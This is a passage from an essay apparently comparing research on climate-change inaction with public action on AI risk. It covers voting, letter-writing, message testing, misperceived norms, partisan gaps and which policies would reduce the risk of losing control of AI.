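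Other critics doubt that averages can explain why one person's emissions matter. Howard Nye, who defends the approach for both voting and personal emissions, describes two of these critics. Bernward Gesang thinks it may be impossible for one person's emissions to make a morally relevant difference. Julia Nefsky argues that expected consequences can't explain our reasons in cases where there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful. For example, a summer can get hotter in tiny steps, with no particular step making it harmful.

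Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks on what grounds anyone can claim that individuals cause no climate harm. This is a good question because nobody can observe what would have happened if Sinnott-Armstrong had stayed at home. Broome has the stronger argument about expected harm. He adds, in the abstracts collected in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, that the harm from emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity, the assumption needed to multiply tons by a price.

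Even if a person's emissions can be expected to do harm, cutting them may not be the best use of that person's money. Buying offsets, which means paying a company to cut emissions elsewhere, costs around $10 per ton by Broome's figures. Spending $10 this way extends lives by 4 hours, while giving it to a malaria charity extends them by more than 500. He therefore thinks that utilitarianism, which tells people to do the most good they can, mostly doesn't require them to spend their own money on cutting emissions. He thinks it does require them to push their governments to act, through voting and activism. Sinnott-Armstrong also wants people to put their effort into collective action, so the two sides broadly agree about politics despite disagreeing about the Sunday drive.

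The $370 also shouldn't be taken at face value, because giving something up doesn't always avoid the emissions that an online calculator assigns to it. An airline may fly the plane with one seat empty, and when one person buys less gasoline, the price falls slightly and someone else buys more.

### What is open to someone who worries about AI

The table gives rough judgments of how easily a person can carry out each of the main options and how effectively each would reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI (its response efficacy).

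| Action | Ability to perform it | Response efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on the issue | Easy for most citizens, but only at elections, and only if the candidates differ on AI | Very small chance of a large effect |
| Writing to a representative | Takes a few minutes for someone who knows what to ask for | Low for one letter, higher if few others write or many write together |
| Donating | Easy for people with money to spare | Unknown, and depends on the organization |
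| Protesting | Takes time, and someone has to organize a protest nearby | Low for one extra person |
| Refusing AI products | Easy for a chatbot, hard if an employer requires it | Probably very low |
| Opposing a data center | Easy for people who live near a proposed site | High for that site, low for the wider risk |
| Objecting inside an AI company | Open only to employees, who may risk their jobs | Potentially high, but depends on the employee's role |

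Most of these actions are no harder for AI than for climate. Writing to a senator about AI takes the same effort as writing about methane. The large difference is in refusing products. Canceling a $20 monthly subscription (an example price) costs the company $240 a year, but the company has already trained the model and will probably train the next one too. The customer may also move to a less careful competitor. Each cancellation adds to the lost revenue, so enough of them could slow a company down, but nobody can say how much each one improves safety.

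Donations are the best candidate for a divisible contribution to AI safety, because more money pays for more hours of research or campaigning. People therefore have a private way to help, but here too they can't estimate how much each contribution helps. A malaria charity can estimate how many lives it saves, while an organization that works to prevent an unprecedented disaster has no record of disasters prevented on which to base an estimate.

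Opposing a data center does little for someone who fears losing control of AI, since the company can build elsewhere.

Employees of AI companies have more opportunities to influence AI than anyone else. They can raise a concern with managers, refuse a task, warn a regulator or quit. Suppose a committee of five votes on whether to release a new model, and four of the members vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way. The fifth member decides the outcome whenever the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5 percent of the time, compared with a chance of 1 in 8 million for the voter in the Senate election.

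Few employees sit on such a committee. An engineer who quits in protest may achieve little if the company replaces her within a month, and her replacement may worry less than she did. The effect of her quitting depends on the difference between what she would have done in the job and what her replacement does. She also gives up her chance to object the next time. An employee who knows something the public doesn't may do more by reporting it than by resigning quietly, though a confidentiality agreement can make reporting harder.

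### Why a worried person may not write

Ajzen's equation predicts an intention from attitude, subjective norm and perceived behavioral control. It shows how someone can be very worried about AI and still not write to a senator. Suppose a man would like a law requiring outside tests of advanced models. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented, as are the weights (0.4, 0.2 and 0.4), which are the same as in the green tariff example.

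His attitude toward writing is 6, because he wants the law but doubts that a letter would help. His subjective norm is 2, because nobody he knows has ever mentioned such a letter. His perceived control is 3, because he doesn't know whether there is a bill or what he should ask for. His intention is

0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.0

A frightening documentary might improve his attitude toward writing, but even if that attitude rose to 10, the highest possible score, his intention would be only 5.6. Suppose instead that a friend tells him she is writing about a particular bill, asks him to do the same and sends him a draft. If that raises his subjective norm to 7 and his control to 8, his intention becomes 7.0, although he is no more worried than before.

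This is why inaction on AI may reflect a lack of opportunity more than a weak attitude. Steg makes the same point about climate: motivated people may not act when they face major barriers, so wide-scale action requires changes to the system around them. In *Why aren't we acting for the climate?*, Salovaara, Oikarinen and Lauri (2025) propose that the sustainability movement has a gap between agency and action as well as between knowledge and action. People may know what needs to change, but others control the resources they would need to change it. This is still a hypothesis that they plan to study, but it fits most people who worry about AI fairly well.

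A lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation, though. Anyone can write to a senator that AI worries them, even without a bill to cite or a draft to copy, and someone who worried enough would probably work out how. Researchers could test whether people lack opportunity or worry too little by recruiting people who say they fear an AI catastrophe. A random half would get the name of a bill, a draft letter and an address, and the other half would get an article about the danger. If many more people in the first group wrote, they had lacked opportunity. If hardly anyone in either group wrote, the researchers would still have to find out whether people cared too little or thought letters were pointless.

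### Is the lack of private action a loss?

Private action on climate may make people feel less need for larger measures. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a version of this worry in 2019. In six experiments, they asked people to imagine being policymakers who could introduce a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Some participants could also make green electricity the default, and were free to choose both policies.

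The table shows how many participants supported the tax. In the first four rows, some participants could also choose the default and others couldn't. In the last three, everyone decided on both policies, and only the order differed.

| Participants | Support for the tax, alone or first (%) | Support with the default available or first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First online sample | 70 | 55 |
| Second online sample | 72 | 63 |
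| Second online sample, told more about the tax's costs | 46 | 38 |
| Third online sample, told more about the tax's costs | 45 | 26 |
| Fourth online sample | 61 | 43 |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76 | 59 |
| Fifth online sample | 70 | 60 |

Support fell every time, although three of the seven differences (the second, third and last rows) could be due to chance. A default for retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once. The tax also didn't reduce support for the default when the tax came first. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think that the default gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Participants rated the default about as effective as the tax, or more so, but it is less effective. In the last experiment, telling people how little the default would achieve brought support for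 the tax back up to 72 percent and hardly changed support for the default.

The decisions in these experiments were hypothetical. More importantly, a green default is a policy, so the experiments show that a small policy can displace a larger one, not that recycling makes people vote against carbon taxes.

Hagmann and his coauthors cite two other studies that come closer to that. Werfel found in 2017 that reminding people of what they had already done to save energy reduced their support for government action on climate change. Verena Tiefenbeck and colleagues found in 2013 that residents who had been encouraged to save water used more electricity. The second finding is less relevant to politics, because one private action displaced another.

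On the other hand, people who do one thing for the climate usually do others too, as in the experiment across 63 countries. This doesn't show that small acts lead to larger ones, because people who care more will do more of everything. The experiments on displacement are better evidence of cause and effect, but they mostly measured opinions a few minutes later. Someone who insulates her house might feel that afternoon that she has done enough, and still join a climate group the next year because of the people she met while doing it. A better test would be to randomly offer some households help with a private action and then track their votes, letters and donations for a few years.

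The lack of private action on AI therefore has an advantage, because few people can tell themselves that they have already done their part at home. But a small policy could have the same effect as the green default. If voters thought warning labels on chatbots would keep AI under control, some might stop supporting stricter laws.

Having no AI equivalent to cutting one's own emissions has drawbacks too. Broome notes that people who cut their emissions show that they care, which may help to move their government. Neighbors can see solar panels on a roof, but they can't see that someone is worried about AI. Private action also gives people who would never go to a meeting or write a letter something useful to do. In the invented example, the woman who avoids two tons a year saves 8 hours of life even if she never votes. If she worried about AI instead and took no part in politics, she could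 give money and hope that the organization spent it well.

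## Which climate findings carry over to AI

A campaigner who wants people to act on AI might copy whatever worked for climate change. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Concern about AI is widespread but inactive.
2. Concern about climate change was inactive for known reasons.
3. The same reasons keep people from acting on AI.
4. So what moved people to act on climate would move them to act on AI.

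The argument that concern about AI is dormant makes most sense for fear of catastrophe, because people already actively oppose data centers. Inaction among people who fear catastrophe is plausible but has not been measured. Researchers have good candidate explanations for why people who worry about the climate do so little, but much of the evidence is correlational, so the causes are not firmly established.

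### Do the same reasons apply?

Some climate findings carry over to AI. People learn about both risks secondhand, both compete with prices and wages for attention, and one letter rarely changes a law about either.

Other climate findings fit AI poorly. Much of the climate gap consists of people not taking private actions that are expensive or tiring, and few such actions exist for AI. Not knowing what to ask for is probably a bigger obstacle on AI than on climate. It isn't clear whether several of the social reasons for the gap apply to AI, because we don't know how often anyone asks worried people to do something about it or whether they discuss it with friends.

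A remedy that works for climate might not work for AI, even if people fail to act on both for the same reasons, because the remedy may depend on conditions that are missing for AI. Suppose two homeowners waste heat because neither thinks about it. One buys gas from a utility, which can send her a report comparing her use with her neighbors'. The other burns wood he cuts himself, so nobody has the figures to send him a similar report.

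Even if AI were exactly like climate, campaigners should expect only small or short-lived effects. The climate turnout campaigns raised turnout by roughly one voter in 100, and the best message in the large advocacy experiment had no detectable effect two weeks later.

The climate findings therefore need separate verdicts.

| Climate finding | Does it carry over? | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
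| Attitudes predict acts better when the question matches the act | Yes | Attitudes toward writing to a senator about an AI bill predict letters much better than worry about AI does |
| People act more when they feel able to | Yes, if a useful action exists | People who receive a bill's name and a draft letter write more often than people who receive an article about the danger |
| Defaults and feedback change household behavior | Mostly no | A default changes how much people use AI, but not what companies build |
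| Correcting misperceived norms raises support | Only if people underestimate others' concern | People guess too low, and those who learn the true figure do more than a control group |
| Collective efficacy leads to action | Yes, if campaigners can point to a real success | An account of a real victory produces more letters than the same request without it |
| Making the risk concrete raises concern | Probably for attention, unproven for action | A concrete account of losing control produces more letters than an abstract account of the same risk |

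### Questions, control and defaults

The compatibility principle is the safest finding to carry over because it isn't specific to climate. It held for contraception, and there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models talked to participants about one of eight petitions. Those who had a persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a comparison group in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the conversations that changed attitudes most did not reliably produce the most signatures. The first experiment compared only 15 versions of the conversation, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation between attitude change and signing. AI was the persuader here rather than the thing people worried about, but the same lesson applies to AI campaigns,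 so those that want signatures should count signatures when they test messages.

Perceived control should matter for AI too, but helping people feel able to write a letter is only worthwhile if the letter could do some good. Worried people may also not think of political action at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people in focus groups cared deeply about AI's effect on jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who thinks this way may never consider writing to her senator, even if she feels able to.

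If almost everyone feels powerless over AI, an ordinary survey could miss how much control matters, as it would in the town with no railway. An experiment that gives some people an easy way to act avoids this problem.

Defaults and feedback are the climate tools least useful for AI. A utility can put a household on a green tariff because the household buys a measurable quantity of electricity, but households don't buy AI risk in measurable amounts. Selling phones with their AI features switched off would change how people use the phones without making advanced models any safer. A company could adopt a default, such as delaying every release until outside testers approve it, but studies of households provide little evidence about whether managers would stick to it.

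The exception is feedback on political acts. The Pennsylvania letters that showed people their own voting records didn't depend on the environment as an issue, so they should work about as well on people who worry about AI. Those people would be hard to find in the voter files, since demographics seem to be a poor guide. In Clearer Thinking's analysis of American data from October 2025, the statistical model accounted for only 8 percent of the differences in concern about AI.

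### Do people underestimate how many others worry about AI?

Americans badly underestimated how many people in their country worried about climate change. There seems to be no published research on whether they also underestimate worry about AI, so any claim that people who worry about AI wrongly think they are alone is a guess.

*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but 4 percent did so when they got the chance. Participants guessed that about 34 percent were willing and 23 percent had given. Across many questions, they underestimated large shares and overestimated small ones.

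The same habit of guessing too close to 50 percent would produce errors about AI even if people had no particular misconceptions about it. Suppose, for illustration, that guesses fall halfway between the truth and 50 percent. If 89 percent of adults support a policy, people would guess about 70 percent. If 3 percent have written to an official about AI (a hypothetical figure), people would guess about 27 percent. They would underestimate support for the policy and greatly overestimate how many people have acted.

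Correcting the first error may not lead to action. When Tiede and colleagues told people that 68 percent were willing to give, more people said they were willing too, but donations didn't clearly change. This counts against the earlier finding that such information made Americans give more to a climate charity, although the two experiments set up donations differently. Tiede says that comparing promises with donations has limits, and that people might give more if they had more time and could choose the recipient.

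The error may also differ between countries. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* covered 11 countries. In seven of them, people underestimated how many of their compatriots thought humans were the main cause of climate change, by 12 percentage points in Brazil but only 1 in Canada. In the other four, they overestimated it, including by 17 points in China. Telling people that "more people agree with you than you think" would therefore be false in some countries, so campaigners need to measure the misperception before trying to correct it.

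### Believing that a group can win

The winning climate message in the advocacy experiment described campaigns that had succeeded. An AI campaign could honestly do the same only if it had a success to describe. The moratoriums on data centers are the obvious candidates, and they may show residents that they can beat a large company, but they don't show that anyone can get a company to build a safer model.

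Research on collective efficacy and AI seems to be rare or absent. *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, a study of climate activism, gives some reason to doubt that efficacy alone explains people's willingness to join collective action. That willingness correlated at .29 with efficacy (the belief that the group could succeed), at .51 with seeing the climate crisis as a future existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), and at .72 with thinking of oneself as an activist.

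If the same held for AI, people who feared extinction might be the most willing to join a movement. But committed activists may come to see the threat as existential because they spend time with people who talk about it that way. The study also measured willingness, which is a poor measure of whether people actually take part.

### What happens when people read about AI risks

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction are a bad way to get the public to act, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that nobody has directly tested whether these mechanisms apply to AI.

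A survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Across all participants, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

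Messages about jobs did best overall. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as least compelling. Existential risk came last, though it did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

The method forces people to choose, which is useful because they might otherwise call all 18 messages compelling. But it only ranks the messages, so it doesn't show whether any of them would get people to act. Nobody in the survey had the chance to sign or send anything.

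Ranking messages by how compelling people find them can favor one that prompts less action. Suppose 90 of 100 people find the jobs message more compelling, but none of them would write to a senator because of it. The other ten find the extinction message more compelling, and five of them would write. These numbers are invented, but small, very worried minorities have started many movements.

The test also can't show that the extinction messages did worse because they were abstract. The messages about jobs were more concrete, but they were also about a different subject, which people may consider more likely. A better comparison would keep the subject the same. Half of the participants could read that AI might escape human control, while the other half read a detailed account of how a particular system did so.

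Experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) suggest that perceived likelihood matters. The three studies ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news items about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. In the third study, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but thought the two would have about equal impact if they happened.

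Reading about existential risks made people think AI was more capable of causing them. The increase was 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7 and 6 percent of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent level three or four would look significant by chance.

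The studies mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already does, and found no consistent sign of this. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, a result just short of significance after correction. The larger third study found a slight, statistically insignificant increase.

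Both teams could be right, since warnings about extinction can make the danger seem a little more real and still be less compelling than warnings about jobs. Neither result shows what people would do. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition, but the main text of their article reports only the results for beliefs.

Talk of extinction might also distract institutions and regulators, not just individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether such talk affects which problems institutions fund and regulators work on.

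A longer discussion may change beliefs much more than five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median probability that audience members gave to an existential catastrophe from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more. But people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are unusual, as the starting median of 50 percent suggests. The study also had no comparison group and did not track whether attendees later acted on their views, such as by writing letters.

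Concrete stories seem to attract attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searching is a behavior, but it takes very little effort, and such spikes often pass quickly. The 63-country climate experiment is another reason for caution, because reading about nearby disasters made people believe in climate change slightly more but plant fewer trees.

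### Would action on jobs reduce the risk of catastrophe?

If people respond best to messages about jobs, someone who fears an AI catastrophe could campaign on jobs and hope that the resulting laws help with both problems. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend something close to this. They argue that many separate worries can add up to a general demand for regulation, as concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security became a single cause, "the environment." A law written in response to one harm might then require tests, audits and whistleblower protections that also help against much larger dangers.

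They don't claim that this will happen by itself. Pressure about everyday harms could produce nothing more than age limits on chatbots.

Whether it works depends on what people ask for. The table gives rough judgments of what several policies would do.

| Policy | Effect on jobs | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers | Helps some of them | None |
| A tax on replacing workers with AI | Slows replacement | Slight, by reducing demand for AI |
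| Age limits on chatbots | None | None |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | Small | Moderate, if companies expect to pay |
| Independent tests before release | Small | Large, if the tests look for loss of control and can stop a release |
| A limit on training more capable models | Delays some replacement | Large, if companies can't avoid it |

The policies that most obviously help workers do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. Likewise, a test showing that an AI system is under control does not help a worker who loses her job to it. Trippenbach and colleagues' main example of a law with wider benefits starts from chatbot suicides, a concern about children and mental health. That concern is a better starting point than jobs for policies that also reduce catastrophic risk, because checking whether a chatbot endangers teenagers at least means testing it before release.

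People who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction can both support slowing AI development by limiting more capable models. But their alliance might not last, because a government could offer the first group generous unemployment benefits instead of limiting the models.

A campaign could try out a message about jobs before spending much money on it. It could recruit some people with that message and others with a message about losing control of AI, then ask both groups a month later which laws they support. The strategy would look much better if the people recruited with the jobs message also supported strict testing, and still did after learning about a retraining program.

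Campaigners would also have to be honest about their aims. People who joined to protect their jobs could reasonably feel misled if they learned that the organizers mainly wanted something else.

### Experts, remedies, speed and personal benefit

Climate campaigners can truthfully say that nearly all climate scientists agree on the basic facts, but AI campaigners cannot cite a similar consensus among AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzes survey answers from 4,260 AI researchers, collected in June and July 2024. Only 9 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an earlier survey. Asked to name their single biggest worry, 3 percent said existential risk.

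The other 97 percent may still take the danger seriously, because the question asked for only one worry, like Gallup's question about the country's top problem. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 11 percent. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which is closely related. The survey is more than two years old and fewer than 8 percent of the people invited took part, but it does show that researchers' worries are scattered.

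Some of the disagreement may come from what experts have read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 41 percent of AI experts who were less familiar with "scalable oversight" (the problem of supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI, compared with 15 percent of those familiar with it. Learning about safety may make experts worry, but experts who already worry may also be more likely to learn about safety.

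AI campaigners can't tell people that experts agree, as climate campaigners can. This may not matter much, because telling people that 99 percent of climate scientists agree didn't increase tree planting. A bigger problem is that someone who doubts the danger of AI can find plenty of qualified people who share the doubt.

The remedy is clearer for climate change than for AI, at least in outline. Emissions have to fall, and they can be measured in tons. People do agree on which AI safety measures sound sensible. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 percent of American adults would require companies to publish safety test results, and the same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before anyone can use them. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, mandatory safety standards beat every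 alternative offered. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and it is easy to tell a pollster that you favor a safety standard. Neither poll shows that anyone knows which standard would prevent a catastrophe, so a campaign could win the law it asks for without much reducing the danger.

AI also changes faster, and a new system can change public debate within months. Support for AI regulation among American local officials rose significantly between 2022 and 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a likely reason, though other events could have contributed. If concern about AI jumps after visible events, a campaign should have its bill and draft letter ready before the next one. Because AI changes so quickly, people might also respond differently now than they did in the headline experiments, which are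 from 2024.

Personal benefit may matter less than it seems. Frequent users worried less about AI in the Chapman survey, but Marketplace notes that it is hard to tell whether familiarity builds trust or enthusiasts use AI more. The pattern reverses between countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Both patterns can hold if rich countries have more users and more worriers, but the most frequent users within each country worry least.

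Some heavy AI users may even be promising recruits for campaigns about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group of "Tech-Positive Urbanites," who use AI eagerly, worry about their jobs and protest more than average. The group shows that people can both use AI and campaign about it, but not that using AI makes people active, because the researchers singled it out partly for its members' likelihood of taking civic action. A carbon tax raises the price of a driver's own gasoline, whereas a safety test might only make a chatbot user wait a little longer for the next version.

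### Party division

Climate policy divides American voters by party far more than AI does. In Pew Research Center's October 2026 survey, the share of voters who called the environment and climate policy very important to their vote differed by 51 percentage points between supporters of Democratic and Republican candidates. For AI, the gap was 20 points.

The table compares this with other questions. The figures on job worries come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March 2026 survey of 1,330 adult citizens and cover only respondents with jobs. The figures on general concern come from a 2025 Pew survey described in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025).

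| Question | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and climate policy very important to vote | 15 | 66 | 51 |
| AI very important to vote | 34 | 54 | 20 |
| Abortion very important to vote | 43 | 49 | 6 |
| Dislike leaders who support data centers nearby | 44 | 75 | 31 |
| Worried about losing job or hours to AI | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50 | 51 | 1 |

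AI's partisan gap of 20 points is about average, since half of the 16 issues in Pew's October survey had gaps that size or smaller. Climate is the exception. It divided voters more than any other issue except investigations into Donald Trump and his administration.

These gaps also compare how important each party considers an issue, so a small gap doesn't mean the parties agree. Abortion has one of the smallest gaps in the survey, yet the two parties want nearly opposite things. On AI, voters in both parties often want the same thing. The AI Policy Institute's full report calls partisan differences in its poll negligible, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that in the Annenberg survey, roughly equal shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to control AI.

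Politicians may be more divided by party than voters are. Among the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, those from different parties had fairly similar views of AI's effects, but Republicans were consistently less supportive of government regulation.

The agreement among voters may not last either. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023. The parties were equally concerned in 2025, and Democrats now give AI more weight when they vote. This could be the start of a partisan divide like the one over climate, but Pew asked about concern in the earlier surveys and about voting in the latest one. Asking the 2025 question again would help show whether the parties are moving apart.

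If AI remains less divisive than climate change, messages about AI could do better among Republicans than the climate messages did, most of which barely affected them. A campaign could lose that advantage by presenting AI as another environmental cause.

### Would public pressure change anything?

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the public isn't the obstacle. If nine in ten adults already support independent review of powerful AI systems, persuading the tenth will hardly matter. The obstacle may instead be that companies have too much influence, that governments fear falling behind other countries, or that nobody knows how to write a law that works. The last explanation has some support, because the local officials felt unprepared to make decisions about AI.

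Public support for a policy is different from pressure on politicians to adopt it. A senator can safely ignore an opinion that nine in ten voters hold if none of them will base their vote on it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions largely determine policy. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that historians and other experts have credited with influencing policy since 1945. The count shows that pressure can work, but not how often, because it leaves out the groups that failed.

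The local moratoriums on data centers suggest that officials respond to opposition, at least when they can refuse permission. Controlling a model that a company trains in another state is harder. Public pressure might therefore be necessary to pass strict AI laws but not enough to make those laws good. An organizer could test whether letters from residents affect votes by randomly choosing half of a list of legislative districts, getting residents there to write to their legislators, and comparing how legislators in the two halves vote.

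### People who doubt the risk

Another objection is that many people don't think AI will cause a catastrophe, so their inaction is consistent with their beliefs. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction has no reason to write to their senator about it. Others have mixed views. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* cites a January 2023 survey in which 46 percent of Americans thought AI would do equal amounts of harm and good.

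This is correct, and it limits the use of the climate research. If-then plans, draft letters and stories of past victories help people who already want to act. They give a skeptic no reason to worry and are no substitute for evidence. Persuading the man requires arguing about whether the danger is real.

He might still support some precautions. People insure houses they don't expect to burn down, and a person who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent may want independent tests if they are cheap. But that support is a separate attitude, and a survey would have to ask him about the tests to measure it.

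The objection also applies to people who say they are worried. They could close the gap between their worry and their actions by doing more or by worrying less, and worrying less is better if the danger turns out to be smaller than they think.
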